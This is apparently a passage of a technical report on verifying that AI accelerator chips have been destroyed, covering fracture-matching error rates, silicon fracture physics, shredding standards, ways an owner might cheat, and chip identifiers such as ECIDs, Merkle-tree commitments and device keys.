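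Trejos and colleagues found that how a tape was separated affected the scores of true fits but hardly changed those of non-fits. Tape cut with scissors scored higher than tape torn by hand, even though a cut edge looks plainer. Medium-quality tape scored higher than either cheap or expensive tape. When the team trained neural networks to compare images of the edges, the networks' errors were also mostly false non-matches, and their frequency also varied with separation method and tape quality. A single error rate for "tape" would therefore depend on the mix of separation methods and tape qualities in the test samples.

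The team also simulated fragments with part of the edge missing by deleting runs of bins from the records of 1,098 tape comparisons and 600 textile samples. Comparisons could still be accurate with as little as 35 per cent of the width of a tape or 40 per cent of a textile edge, but uncertainty grew as the edge got shorter. One pair scored 43 over its full width, while two different stretches of it, each a third of the width, scored 20 and 80. An examiner who received only the second stretch might well have declared a fit. For expensive tape torn by hand, Trejos and colleagues advise against comparing partial edges at all.

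An owner or a shredder may determine which part of a broken die survives, so these tape results are a reason for caution with dies, even though tape and silicon have little else in common. If accuracy on dies were also 90 per cent, an inspector checking 10,000 pairs would get about 1,000 wrong.

### How errors fall with edge length

Yekutieli, Shor and colleagues directly measured how error varies with edge length in *Physical Matching Verification* (2012). They tore strips of silicone rubber and metal-coated paper in a testing machine and broke strips of Perspex, a brittle acrylic plastic. (Their report calls the rubber "silicon", but it is not the material used in computer chips.) They scanned the pieces and reduced each edge to a flat outline. Software then aligned a segment of one outline with a segment of another and calculated the average distance between them.

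A person had marked corresponding points along each pair of edges, so the software had a record of which segments belonged together. Some of the non-matching examples paired segments from different positions along two edges that did belong together. For each material and length, the team chose the cut-off distance that minimised the sum of the false-match and false-non-match rates. Random guessing would give a sum of 100 per cent. The last two columns below follow from the totals and likelihood ratios that Yekutieli and colleagues report.

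| Material | Edge length | Sum of both error rates | False matches | False non-matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicone rubber | 0.125 cm | 22.7% | 14% | 8.5% |
| Silicone rubber | 1 cm | 0.69% | 0.41% | 0.28% |
| Silicone rubber | 3 cm | 0.016% | 0.009% | 0.007% |
| Coated paper | 1 cm | 38% | 19% | 19% |
| Coated paper | 4 cm | 8.5% | 5.3% | 3.2% |
| Perspex | 1 cm | 40% | 13% | 27% |
| Perspex | 2 cm | 17% | 13% | 4% |
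| Perspex | 5.33 cm | 4.1% | 2.2% | 1.9% |

Longer edges gave fewer errors in every material, but the material mattered at least as much. A 0.25 cm edge of rubber was about as informative as a 4 cm edge of paper. Yekutieli and colleagues attribute this to how well one side of a break predicts the other. Torn paper has a very detailed edge, but the tear distorts the two sides differently. The two sides of a Perspex break fit almost exactly, but they are so straight and smooth that many unrelated edges would fit nearly as well. Rubber edges are detailed enough to be distinctive, and the two sides still match.

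Perspex is the only brittle material of the three. A processor die is at most about 3 cm along a side, and the error rate for a Perspex edge of that length would fall between the table's 17 per cent and 4 per cent. These figures are for matching by outline alone, without the relief of the broken face, any pattern crossing the break or the option of an inconclusive verdict. Examiners use all three, and Yekutieli and colleagues expect lower error rates in real casework.

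With a stricter cut-off that accepted only the closest half of the true pairs, the false-match rate for 5.33 cm of Perspex would fall from 2.2 to about 0.06 per cent. But the false non-match rate would be 50 per cent, so 5,000 pairs would fail in a batch of 10,000 honest pairs.

For 1 cm of rubber, the same strict cut-off gives a reported likelihood ratio of about 5 × 10<sup>10</sup>. The team had 155,022 non-matching examples of that length, but these overlapped heavily because they were segments of just two dozen strips. Even if they had been independent and none had passed, they could support a ratio of only about 26,000, because the false-match rate could still be as high as 3 in 155,022. The higher reported figure comes from the tail of a smooth curve fitted to the data.

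Yekutieli and colleagues cite a similarly optimistic calculation by Leitão and Stolfi, who estimated the useful information in a ceramic edge and put the chance that two random 10.8 mm edges would be indistinguishable from a true match at about 1 in 4 million. Ceramic and Perspex break differently, so the two results do not contradict each other, but the gap between 1 in 4 million and 13 per cent is a good reason to count errors on the material being examined.

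### Checking 10,000 labelled pairs

Suppose the owner of the 10,000 H100s breaks each processor die in two and puts the halves of each die in a labelled bag. An inspector checking only whether the two pieces in each bag belong together must make 10,000 comparisons.

False matches are a small problem here, provided the false-match rate really is 1 in 10,000. If 100 of the bags contained pieces from different dies, the expected number accepted by mistake would be 100/10,000, or 0.01. False non-matches are a bigger problem. At a false non-match rate of 6 per cent, which the steel results do not rule out, 594 of the other 9,900 bags would fail even though their pieces came from the same die. The inspector would have about 694 failures, and only one in seven would be a real mismatch.

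| False non-match rate | Honest bags that fail | Real mismatches among all failures |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 594 | 14% |
| 1% | 99 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 91% |

If an inspector had to excuse hundreds of failures as ordinary wear, a cheat could pass off deliberate mismatches as wear too. Measuring the failures again might not help much. Thompson and colleagues imaged one set of knives three times and found no significant difference between the results (p-values from 0.21 to 0.32). The microscope therefore seems consistent, but a fragment that fails because of a damaged face will probably fail again.

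### Searching an unsorted pile

The task is far harder if the labels are lost or the inspector does not trust them. Suppose the inspector can still tell left halves from right halves. Comparing each of 10,000 left halves with each of 10,000 right halves takes 100 million comparisons, of which only 10,000 are true pairs. A false-match rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce about 10,000 false matches. Even if the software found every true pair, about half of its declared matches would be wrong.

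For any one left half, there are 9,999 wrong partners, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing. The probability that at least one passes is 63 per cent. An inspector who stopped at the first partner that passed would often have the wrong one.

The number of comparisons grows roughly with the square of the number of fragments. If the inspector could not tell left halves from right halves, 20,000 halves would form about 200 million pairs and yield about 20,000 false matches. If a machine had broken each die into ten pieces, the 100,000 fragments would form about 5 billion pairs and yield about 500,000 false matches at the same error rate. Sorting the fragments by model or by their position on the die would reduce these totals, because the inspector could skip pairs that could not have been neighbours.

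### The odds in a large pool

If a fragment has exactly one true partner among 10,000 candidates, the prior odds for any one of them are 1 to 9,999. To be 99 per cent sure of a match, the inspector needs posterior odds of 99 to 1. The likelihood ratio must therefore be:

99 × 9,999 = 989,901

This is nearly one million. The steel results, which assume even prior odds, look much weaker in a pool this large.

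| Result | Probability with even prior odds | Likelihood ratio | Probability with 10,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson and colleagues' cut-off | 88.14% | 7.4 | 0.07% |
| Weakest true pair, rods and casts | 99.96% | 2,500 | 20% |
| Weakest true pair, twisted knives | 99.999% | 100,000 | 91% |
| Weakest true pair, hacksaw blade (trained on rods) | 99.9994% | 167,000 | 94% |

The probabilities for the rods and the twisted knives are lower limits, so the actual ratios may be higher. The rows are also not strictly comparable, because the studies used different settings for the model's tails, and those settings affect the largest ratios most.

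The cut-off of 0.8814 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of only about 7, meaning that a matching pair is about 7 times as likely as a non-matching pair to score right at the cut-off. Just 1 in 10,000 non-matching pairs scores above the cut-off, but that rate overstates the evidence for a pair that scores just above it. An inspector working with a large pool should use the likelihood ratio itself and set a new cut-off to suit the prior odds.

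If an inspector were 99 per cent sure of each match, about 100 of 10,000 matches would still be wrong. To be 99 per cent sure that the whole batch contained no error, the inspector would need an error rate of about one in a million per match, which requires a likelihood ratio of about 10<sup>10</sup>. An experiment with a few dozen specimens cannot validate a ratio that large.

The other candidates can help. If exactly one candidate is the true partner and all were equally likely beforehand, the probability that candidate i is the partner is its own likelihood ratio divided by the sum for the whole pool:

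P<sub>i</sub> = LR<sub>i</sub> / (LR<sub>1</sub> + LR<sub>2</sub> + … + LR<sub>10,000</sub>)

In Dawood and colleagues' tests, every non-matching pair had a ratio of about 0.005 or less. If that were true of all 9,999 wrong partners, their ratios would add up to no more than 50, and a true partner with a ratio of 2,500 would have a 98 per cent probability of being the match, instead of 20 per cent. A pool of 10,000 would probably contain some wrong partners with higher ratios than any non-matching pair among the 270 tested, so 98 per cent is optimistic.

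This calculation also assumes that the true partner is in the pile. If the owner has removed it, the probabilities still add up to 100 per cent, and the formula will assign most of that to whichever wrong fragment matches best. The inspector would have to include "none of these" as another possibility, with a prior probability that reflects how likely the owner is to cheat, which cannot be estimated from the broken surfaces.

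### Comparisons that nobody counts

Each pair of fragments, counted so far as one comparison, may involve many. VanderPlas, Carriquiry and Hofmann describe this problem in *Hidden Multiple Comparisons Increase Forensic Error Rates* (2024), using a cut wire and the tool that may have cut it. The wire is much narrower than the tool's blade, so an examiner has to slide the marks on the wire along the blade to find where they agree best. Each position is another chance for a coincidental match, but the examiner reports only one conclusion.

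If a single position has a false-match rate of p and there are m independent positions, the chance of at least one false match is:

1 − (1 − p)<sup>m</sup>

Yekutieli and colleagues' matching program searches this way. A user marks a segment on one edge, and the program compares it with segments of the same length along the other edge and ranks them by fit. The steel studies avoided the problem by measuring from a known corner of each specimen.

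If a fragment of a die has lost its corners, an inspector might have to try matching it at many positions along an edge. Thompson and colleagues say their method tolerates a position error of up to 20 per cent of a map's width, or 110 µm. If the same held for dies, an inspector could slide a 1.65 mm strip along a 3 cm edge in steps of 220 µm, which gives about 130 positions. With a false-match rate of 1 in 10,000 at each position, the rate for the whole edge would be about 1.3 per cent, or about 1.3 million false matches across 100 million pairs of fragments. Neighbouring positions overlap, so the effective number of comparisons is somewhat smaller, but a fragment with several broken edges would increase it.

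The remedy is to test the procedure as inspectors would use it. If they will search for the best alignment, a validation study should run the same search on its non-matching pairs and report the false-match rate for the best score found.

### Errors that somebody arranges

All these rates describe non-matching pairs that nobody chose for their similarity. Thompson and colleagues compared each base with every wrong tip in its set. That is a reasonable model of a crime scene, where an innocent suspect's knife might match a broken tip by coincidence. But a hardware owner who wants a false match can choose which fragments to present.

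Suppose such an owner needs a match for one particular fragment and has 10,000 other broken dies. With the same microscope and software as the inspector, the owner could test them all in private. At a false-match rate of 1 in 10,000, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one would pass, and with 30,000 candidates the chance rises to 95 per cent. The inspector would then compare only the pair that passed and quote an error rate of 1 in 10,000. That rate is correct for a random pair, so it would be badly misleading for a pair the owner had selected because it passed.

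The owner could also alter or copy a surface. The software matched all ten of Dawood and colleagues' casts to bases, although none of the casts had ever been joined to a base. All ten are false matches if the question is whether two objects were once one piece. An inspector would easily notice that a cast is made of silicone, and reproducing a fracture surface in silicon may be much harder. Measuring how hard would require a different kind of trial, in which researchers give skilled people non-matching dies, the matching software and time to prepare, then count how many of their pairs pass.

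## Why silicon and chip packages break the assumptions

The steel method bases its comparison scale on the size of the metal's grains, but a processor die is a single crystal of silicon and has no grains. Thompson and colleagues think the method could extend to glassy metals, polymers and ceramics, once someone finds the right scale for each and verifies the results. They do not mention single crystals. Most of the other materials in an accelerator package also differ from hardened steel, and the memory dies are far thinner than the width of a single map used for steel.

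### A crystal without grains

In steel, a crack tilts whenever it enters a new grain, which leaves the hills and valleys that the method compares. A silicon die is a single crystal, so a crack can cross it without meeting a grain boundary.

A crack in silicon tends to follow a cleavage plane, along which the crystal splits with little energy. Crystallographers label planes with three numbers and use curly brackets for a family of equivalent planes. Silicon cleaves most readily along the {111} and {110} families, although *HR-EBSD analysis of in situ stable crack growth at the micron scale* (2022) also lists {001} and describes a crack that grew along a (131) plane.

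The surface of a chip maker's wafer is usually a {001} plane. Such wafers cleave easily into rectangular dies along scribed lines (Tanner 2016, *Cracks observed to propagate discontinuously on the millisecond timescale*). Two of the {110} planes are vertical beneath those lines, parallel to the sides of the die, while the {111} planes slope at about 55 degrees to the surface. Two dies of the same model may therefore both snap in a straight line parallel to one side. An examiner would learn about as little from the outline of such a break as from the straight, smooth Perspex edges in Yekutieli and colleagues' tests.

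The broken face can be just as plain. In *Dynamic Fracture in Single Crystal Silicon*, Hauch, Holland and colleagues (1999) stretched silicon strips 0.38 mm thick until they cracked along a {111} plane. One face was featureless over an area 1.6 mm long, about the length that the steel method needs. Low-energy cracks left an atomically flat face, while higher-energy cracks left smooth relief of about 30 nanometres over an area of 16 square micrometres. The interferometer in the steel experiments resolves heights of 20 nanometres, so it would barely register this relief.

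Hauch and colleagues wanted these faces to come from pure tension, so they discarded most of their attempts, in which the glue set unevenly and the strip bent as it stretched. That left visible structure on the broken face. A press or shredder bends and twists whatever it breaks, so real debris is probably closer to the discarded samples than to the ones they kept.

### What roughens a break

The roughness of a crack's faces depends strongly on how fast the crack travels. Researchers often give crack speed as a fraction of the Rayleigh wave speed, the speed of a sound wave along the crystal's surface, which is 4.5 to 4.7 km/s in silicon. Wang, Fourmeau and colleagues (2020) studied cracks on {110} planes in *Self-emitted surface corrugations in dynamic fracture of silicon single crystal*, and Gao (2026) tabulates their results in *Crack propagation threshold in single-crystal silicon*. The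 faces were mirror-like up to 0.59 of the Rayleigh speed (about 2.7 km/s), corrugated at 0.67 and jagged at 0.80.

*Velocity correlated crack front and surface marks in single crystalline silicon* (Zhao, Bardel and colleagues, 2018) reports 90 bending tests in which cracks moved at 1,050 to 3,700 m/s. Both slow and fast cracks left Wallner lines, which are shallow ripples that form where sound waves from a flaw on the sample's surface meet the moving crack. On a fast crack, the lines were about 5 µm apart. Above 2,800 m/s, a second set of ripples appeared, 0.5 µm apart and 100 nanometres high.

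These spacings are far below the 50 to 200 µm wavelengths that worked for steel. The interferometer took a height reading about every half micrometre, so it could follow Wallner lines but not the finer ripples. The silicone casts that Dawood and colleagues tested reproduce wavelengths only down to about 20 µm, so they would probably reproduce neither.

The front of a crack can also split into sections that travel on slightly different levels, leaving steps between them. Steps that merge are called river lines because they look like streams joining a river. Kolvin, Cohen and Fineberg (2018), in *Topological defects govern crack front motion and facet formation on broken surfaces*, point out that stepped surfaces are common in both crystals and materials with no crystal structure. They conclude that the steps come from defects in the crack front itself and do not reflect the arrangement of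 the atoms.

Edge flaws and the breaking tool also affect how a wafer breaks. *Flexible solar cells based on foldable silicon wafers with blunted edges* describes bending two wafers until they broke. The untreated wafer cleaved flat, while the wafer with blunted edges cleaved at many sites and had a high density of microcracks. According to *Crack plane deflection and shear wave effects in the dynamic fracture*, pressing on a wafer along a line can produce waves that divert a crack from a {110} plane to a {111} plane, after which it returns to the {110} plane. Zhao and colleagues saw no such diversion in their main cracks, which ran through areas that the bending tool did not touch.

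The evidence on crack speed is inconsistent. *Fractography of Dynamic Crack Propagation in Silicon Crystal* reports instabilities at relatively low speeds and a stable path at high speeds, nearly the opposite of the pattern in Gao's table. Differences in loading may explain the conflict, but a verifier could not predict a broken die's texture from crack speed alone.

Sudden cooling can make silicon break without following its cleavage planes. Deegan, Chheda and colleagues (2003), in *Wavy and rough cracks in silicon*, heated strips of silicon to 378 °C and lowered them into water at 20 °C. Depending on the width of the strip and the dipping speed, the cracks ran straight, branched or formed waves 0.3 to 1 cm long. The wavy cracks had no flat facets down to the 10-nanometre limit of the measurements. Their roughness followed a power law with an exponent of 0.78, similar to values for metal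 alloys full of defects.

### Whether the marks are distinctive

Some of these marks probably differ from one break to the next. Wallner lines start at surface flaws, and two dies are unlikely to have all their flaws in the same places. The wavy cracks also changed direction erratically, even though the wafers were almost perfect crystals.

Other marks may also recur from die to die. The fine ripples arise without any flaw in the material, and their position and angle depend on crack speed, so two cracks moving at the same speed might leave similar ripples. *When crack front makes waves*, from the French research agency CEA, explains a wave pattern that appears when manufacturers split wafers into thinner layers. Sound waves from the crack reflect off the end of the wafer, and the reflections reinforce only certain frequencies. Dies of one model have the same dimensions, so they might reinforce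 the same frequencies. Tanner writes that cracks caused by uneven heating broadly follow the lines of stress in a wafer, so a machine that heated every die in the same way might crack them along similar paths.

Estimating a false-match rate requires knowing how often different broken faces look the same, and the silicon experiments only describe how a broken face looks. Neither Hauch and colleagues nor Deegan and colleagues tried to pick out the two halves of a break from a set of similar ones.

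The right comparison scale for silicon is also unknown. In steel, the distinctive features begin roughly where the power law ends. Deegan and colleagues scanned areas of silicon up to 140 µm across and calculated height differences over at most half that distance, and the power law held throughout. Any transition is therefore probably above 70 µm. Thompson and colleagues recommend maps about ten times as wide as the transition scale, so a silicon map would then have to be at least 0.7 mm wide. Three side by side would need at least 2.1 mm of broken edge, compared with 1.65 mm for steel.

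Slow cracks might leave marks at a more convenient scale. The International Union of Crystallography's *Irregular Silicon Wafer Breakage Studied in Real-time* (2016) describes X-ray films of silicon cracking under thermal stress. The crack tip repeatedly stopped for 1 to 2 milliseconds and then jumped, at an average speed of 0.028 to 0.055 m/s, which implies halts roughly 30 to 110 µm apart. If each halt leaves a line on the broken face, the spacing of the lines might identify a break, but someone would have to check that the lines exist.

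### What a thin edge can offer

Standard silicon wafers are thick enough for a 550 µm map. Those in *Brittle fracture studied by ultra-high-speed synchrotron X-ray diffraction imaging* were 775 µm thick. An unthinned processor die would be about as thick, with just enough room for a 0.7 mm map.

Memory dies are much thinner. *Anisotropic thermal conductivity of high bandwidth memory* (2023) gives measurements of a stack of HBM2, an older generation. TrendForce, a market research firm, lists a typical thickness range for the memory dies in HBM.

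| Part | Thickness | Share of a 550 µm map |
|---|---|---|
| Unthinned wafer | 775 µm | 100% |
| HBM2 base die | 150 µm | 27% |
| HBM2 top memory die | 120 µm | 22% |
| Other HBM2 memory dies | 75 µm | 14% |
| Typical HBM memory die | 30–50 µm | 5–9% |

A memory die 50 µm thick fits only one 50 µm wave across its thickness and none of the longer waves in the steel comparison. At these wavelengths, only the profile along the edge is left to compare. Even a thick die may offer only this profile, because the ridges on Deegan and colleagues' wavy cracks ran straight through the wafer and the surface had no roughness in that direction.

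Counting waves shows how much a profile loses. If f<sub>1</sub> and f<sub>2</sub> are the lowest and highest frequencies in the comparison, a square map of side F and a profile of length L contain about this many separate waves:

map: ½π(f<sub>2</sub>² − f<sub>1</sub>²)F²

profile: (f<sub>2</sub> − f<sub>1</sub>)L

In the frequency range used for steel (5 to 20 waves per millimetre), one 550 µm map contains about 178 waves, and three maps side by side contain about 535. A profile as long as the three maps together, 1.65 mm, contains about 25. A profile would need to be 36 mm long to contain 535 waves, and the side of a processor die is shorter than that.

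But a complete break across a die 25 mm wide would provide 375 waves, 70 per cent of the steel figure. A profile comparison could also use the positions of the crests, which the steel method ignores. A long, thin edge might therefore be distinctive if it survived in one piece and was not a mirror-smooth cleavage.

The circuit pattern can also help. All dies of one model have the same layout, but the place where a crack crosses it can vary. Suppose an examiner can locate a straight break to within 10 µm on a 25 mm die. That gives 2,500 distinguishable positions, so if breaks were equally likely anywhere, two unrelated halves would match about once in 2,500 comparisons. A press with a fixed blade would remove most of this benefit by putting every break in nearly the same place, and an owner could also aim the blade to choose where a die breaks.

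### The rest of the package

Metal, resin, glass fibre and silicon break in different ways. *Thermal Management and Reliability Engineering of Advanced HBM Packages* notes that the materials in an HBM package have markedly different mechanical properties. The table shows how each layer would probably break, based on how its material generally behaves rather than on forensic tests of accelerators.

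| Layer | Likely break | Use for matching |
|---|---|---|
| Metal lid | Bends and tears | Stretching distorts the two edges differently |
| Moulding compound (resin with hard particles) | Cracks around or through the particles | The particles could leave a distinctive texture |
| Base board (resin and woven glass fibre) | Frays, and its layers separate | The weave repeats from board to board, and loose fibres hide the edge |
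| Solder | Stretches or shears, and melts if heated | Each joint is tiny and resembles many others |
| Connecting layer, if silicon | Cleaves | Similar to a thin die |
| Processor and memory dies | Cleave, or crack irregularly | Depends on thickness and how they broke |

Apart from the silicon, the moulding compound is the best candidate for matching, since its particles might make each fracture surface distinctive, as grains do in steel. But even a perfect match on the compound, the lid or the base board would not show that the processor die was broken.

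Someone could remove the valuable silicon from the base board without breaking either. For *Anisotropic thermal conductivity of high bandwidth memory*, researchers melted the solder to remove a connecting layer and the processor and memory on it. They then ground the silicon down to measure it, but a cheat could keep the silicon intact and snap the empty board. The two halves of the board would match, and the melted solder would leave no broken surface to link the board to the missing dies.

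A match on the board is more useful if a single crack runs through the board, the connecting layer and the processor die, because an examiner can then see all three layers at the same broken edge. An inspector should therefore ask for whole packages and check that the silicon is still attached to each half.

### Counting dies and packages

A single accelerator contains many dies. According to TechInsights' *Samsung 12Hi HBM from AMD MI350X Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025), each Samsung memory stack in AMD's MI350X accelerator has 12 memory dies and a base die. TrendForce (2025) reports that the newer HBM4 standard allows 16 memory dies per stack, and TrendForce's *Industry Weigh 825–900 μm HBM Thickness for 20-High Stacks* (2026) describes plans for 20.

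A package with two processor dies and eight stacks of 13 dies contains 106 dies, so a batch of 10,000 packages contains 1.06 million. A fracture match can link the pieces of one die, but it cannot show that two dies came from the same package, just as it cannot link the car mirror in OSAC's example to its housing.

An owner could exploit this by breaking 5,000 packages and presenting the 10,000 processor dies as evidence that 10,000 packages were gone. Every match would be correct and the count would be wrong by a factor of two. If each package should contain n<sub>p</sub> processor dies and n<sub>m</sub> memory stacks, an inspector who has confirmed P destroyed processor dies and M destroyed stacks should credit no more than:

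min(P/n<sub>p</sub>, M/n<sub>m</sub>)

rounded down to a whole number. Mixing dies from different packages then does no harm to the total, provided all the packages are the same model.

An inspector could use the circuit layout to count dies without matching fragments. The inspector would choose a landmark, such as a particular corner, and count only the fragments that include it. Each die has only one of each corner, so 10,000 fragments with the same corner must come from 10,000 different dies, whatever condition the other debris is in. The count does not show what happened to the rest of each die, although a broken edge on a fragment does show that its die broke.

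### Fine shredding and proof

Current destruction standards aim to make stored data unreadable, and some require particles too small to match. ISO/IEC 21964, an international standard for destroying data carriers, grades the destruction of electronic media from E-1 to E-7 and limits particle area at the higher grades. The US National Security Agency (NSA) requires solid-state storage devices that held classified data to be reduced to particles about 2 mm along an edge. The table applies these limits to an 800 mm² die, roughly the size of an H100's.

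| Requirement | Largest particle | Side, if square | Pieces per die, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC E-4 | 30 mm² | 5.5 mm | 27 |
| ISO/IEC E-5 | 10 mm² | 3.2 mm | 80 |
| NSA | 2 mm edge | 2.0 mm | 200 |
| ISO/IEC E-6 | 1 mm² | 1.0 mm | 800 |
| ISO/IEC E-7 | 0.5 mm² | 0.7 mm | 1,600 |

Square particles at grades E-6 and E-7 have sides shorter than the 1.65 mm of shared edge that the steel method needs. Long slivers could still qualify, but there might be few of them. The NSA's 2 mm leaves a margin of 0.35 mm, which is optimistic because two fragments must share the whole 1.65 mm with each other. If the 2 mm pieces lay in rows like bricks, with each row shifted randomly, only about 35 per cent of the edges between rows would share enough length with a single neighbour, and none would if silicon needs 2.1 mm.

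An accelerator may not need such fine shredding. The standards guard against someone recovering data from a surviving fragment of storage, but HBM loses its contents when the power is off, and one crack through a processor die stops it working. A verifier could therefore ask the owner to break each die in two, match the halves, and only then shred them. This adds a step for every die, and the inspector must make sure the halves go into the shredder.

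### Could software reassemble the debris?

If the shredding comes first, computers would have to sort the fragments. At the NSA's particle size, 10,000 processor dies would produce 2 million pieces, which could be paired in about 2 trillion ways. With a false-match rate of 1 in 10,000, there would be about 200 million false matches and only about 4 million true matches.

The circuit layout would help if software could use it to recognise where on the die each piece came from, because it would then compare only pieces from neighbouring positions. In the simplest case, where every die breaks along the same grid, there are about 400 pairs of neighbouring positions and 100 million possible pairings for each. This reduces the total to 40 billion comparisons, with about 4 million false matches. Half of all declared matches would still be wrong, because the pile contains 10,000 dies with the same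 layout.

Pieces with three or four neighbours offer more evidence than this calculation uses, since a wrong piece would have to fit on every side to be accepted. But small pieces have short edges, and the 1 in 10,000 rate assumes edges long enough to match. *Gmd*, the 2026 method that looks for matching hollows and bulges on 3D scans, would find few of them on a flat cleavage face or the edge of a 50 µm memory die. Rebuilding a broken pot, which is one object with varied curves, would not show that software could reassemble a bin of shredded chips that are flat and nearly identical.

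### The missing experiment

A useful trial would begin with dies from the same wafer. They share a crystal orientation, a thickness and a circuit layout, so they are the hardest fair test of whether a method mistakes one break for another. The dies do not need to work, so a manufacturer could supply rejects.

Before testing any matches, researchers should measure how roughness varies with distance, both along the broken edge and across its thickness. The measurements should extend to several millimetres to see whether silicon has a transition like the one in steel. The results would show how large the maps need to be and how much edge a fragment must keep.

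They should then break separate groups of dies by bending, impact, thermal shock, a fixed-blade press and an industrial shredder. If 300 true pairs from one method produced no errors, the upper bound on that method's false non-match rate would be about 1 per cent. Testing all five methods would take 1,500 dies. A 300 mm wafer holds fewer than 90 dies of 800 mm², so the trial would need at least 17 wafers. Thinned memory dies would need their own groups.

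The comparisons should be blind, with one team breaking and labelling the dies and another matching them. Some fragments should have no partner in the set. The matching team should find the best alignment itself and train its software on wafers that are not in the test. Reports should list false matches, false non-matches and inconclusive results separately for each breaking method.

The researchers should then test whole packages, including some from which they have secretly removed a die or a memory stack. This would show how often a crack passes through every layer, how many fragments keep a usable edge, and whether examiners notice that valuable silicon is missing. Tumbling half of the fragments in a bin before comparison would measure the damage from transport.

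Verifiers could also use the trial to decide which breaking method to require, a choice forensic examiners at a crime scene don't have. If bending dies leaves fracture faces too smooth to tell apart but thermal shock leaves distinctive ones, an agreement could specify thermal shock. However, Deegan and colleagues cracked bare strips of silicon, and a die bonded to a lid and a base board may crack quite differently.

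## Connecting the debris to an entry in the register

A fracture surface does not exist until the chip breaks, so the register cannot hold a record of it in advance. An inspector who matches two fragments learns that they came from the same die, but not which die. Even a fully reassembled die could be a factory reject that was never in the register.

Some other identifier has to connect at least one fragment to a register entry, and the connection becomes less certain with each further match. If ten fragments form a row and each match between neighbours has an independent 99 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all nine matches are right is 0.99<sup>9</sup>, or about 91 per cent.

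| Identifier | How to read it | After the die breaks | How to cheat | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed serial number | By eye or with a scanner | Readable if that fragment survives | Print a copy or move the labelled part | Often the lid or circuit board |
| ECID | Electrically | Normally unreadable | Fake the electrical reply | One die |
| Device key | By asking the chip to sign a message | Unusable | Extract the key or relay the reply | The chip that stores the key |
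| Physical unclonable function | Electrically | Lost | Clone the circuit's behaviour | The die that contains it |
| Image of a surface | With a camera or microscope | Readable where the surface survives | Copy the surface | The part in the image |

Electrical identifiers are the hardest to fake, but they stop working when the die breaks. Printed numbers survive but are easy to copy. In *Infra-Red, In Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, bunnie (2023) describes dissolving the packaging of microSD cards all labeled as the same Kingston product. The chips inside varied widely, and bunnie concludes that labels can't be trusted.

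### Reading a number from the die

According to Cankaya's blog post *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, manufacturers typically burn an ECID into one-time fuses on the die while testing the wafer. The number usually encodes the production lot, the wafer and the die's position on it. An inspector can read it through four or five test pins on the circuit board without opening the package. Software can also read it on some products. For example, NVIDIA's *System ECID Information* describes a 512-bit ECID on the company's Drive platform for cars.

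Nobody can restore a blown fuse, so if a blown fuse stores a 1, a cheat can turn zeros into ones but not ones into zeros. Cankaya therefore concludes that nobody can change an ECID electrically to an arbitrary value, though a cheat may still be able to reach some values. For two random n-bit numbers, the chance that blowing more fuses could turn the first into the second is (3/4)<sup>n</sup>. That is about 1 in 100 million for 64 bits, but dies from the same wafer share the bits for lot and wafer, so only the bits for position would have to change. If there were seven of those, the chance would be about 13 per cent. A manufacturer could prevent this by locking the fuses after testing, or by storing the opposite of each bit alongside it, so that any extra blown fuse would make the number invalid.

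Rewriting the fuses any other way would require opening the package and rebuilding the circuit with a focused ion beam, which may leave traces that a laboratory can detect. Faking the reply would be simpler. An ECID is not secret, so a small chip wired to the test pins could report the ECID of an accelerator that is somewhere else.

After the die breaks, the blown fuses are still on one of the fragments. A laboratory might be able to read them under an electron microscope, but this would be slow for 10,000 dies, and impossible where the shredder had destroyed the part of the die with the fuses.

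### A production record that nobody can quietly edit

An inspector who reads an ECID needs a trustworthy list to check it against. Cankaya proposes that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's processor dies, commit cryptographically to its list of chip identifiers. He worries that an insider could edit the records to hide diverted chips. He points out that in August 2025 Taiwanese authorities detained three people, including current and former TSMC employees, over the alleged theft of manufacturing secrets.

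The commitment would use a hash function, H, which turns any input into a short string. Finding another input that gives the same string is not feasible. TSMC would hash each identifier, then hash the results in pairs, and continue until a single string, the root, remained. This structure is known as a Merkle tree. For four chips it works like this:

h<sub>i</sub> = H(ID<sub>i</sub>)

root = H(H(h<sub>1</sub>, h<sub>2</sub>), H(h<sub>3</sub>, h<sub>4</sub>))

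TSMC would publish only the root, with a new one for each batch of chips. Changing any identifier afterwards would change the root, so the edited list would no longer match the published value. To prove that chip 3 was on the list, TSMC would reveal ID<sub>3</sub>, h<sub>4</sub> and H(h<sub>1</sub>, h<sub>2</sub>), and anyone could recalculate the root. With 10 million chips, the proof would need 24 hashes. It also seems necessary to mix a secret random number into each entry before hashing, because ECIDs follow a predictable pattern and an outsider could otherwise guess chip 4's identifier and test the guess against h<sub>4</sub>.

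Cankaya infers that the list exists, despite the title of his post. He writes that TSMC has such a record "in all likelihood", because the ECID standard is more than ten years old and chip makers need to trace manufacturing faults. He cites no confirmation from TSMC.

If the list does exist, a commitment would show what it contained on a given date. It would not show where a chip went after leaving the factory, or whether TSMC had left chips out from the start, a possibility Cankaya considers contrived. TSMC's list would also help little with memory stacks, which other companies make. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) finds that no single technique protects chip production well enough against tampering. It recommends several layers of checks, including neutral outside verifiers and ways of sharing data that protect trade secrets.

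### Keys and manufacturing fingerprints

Anyone who knows an ECID can repeat it, but a chip with a device key can prove its identity without revealing the key. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of Nvidia's processors, describes how they do this. Nvidia fuses a secret key into each processor and issues a certificate for it. When the processor starts, it combines a fused secret with measurements of its firmware to create a second key, which it uses to sign a report on its state. The verifier checks a chain of five certificates leading back to Nvidia, confirms with an Nvidia server that they are all still valid, and compares the measurements in the report with approved values. If the verifier also makes the processor sign a fresh random number, nobody can pass the check by replaying an earlier reply.

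This is much stronger evidence than an ECID, but it requires trust in Nvidia. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) proposes identifying a processor by small differences in its timing instead. That method needs no key from the manufacturer, but the processor still has to be running.

A processor can fail the check even if no one has cheated. NVIDIA warns that it repairs some processors of the H100's generation by blowing fuses to switch off faulty memory channels, which changes the measurements and can cause the check to fail with certain driver versions.

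The key may not be on the processor die. One type of Nvidia switch system stores identity keys in an external security chip, an internal one or a standard security module, depending on the component. If an accelerator kept its key in an external chip, an owner could move that chip to a decoy board. The register therefore needs to record which chip holds each key.

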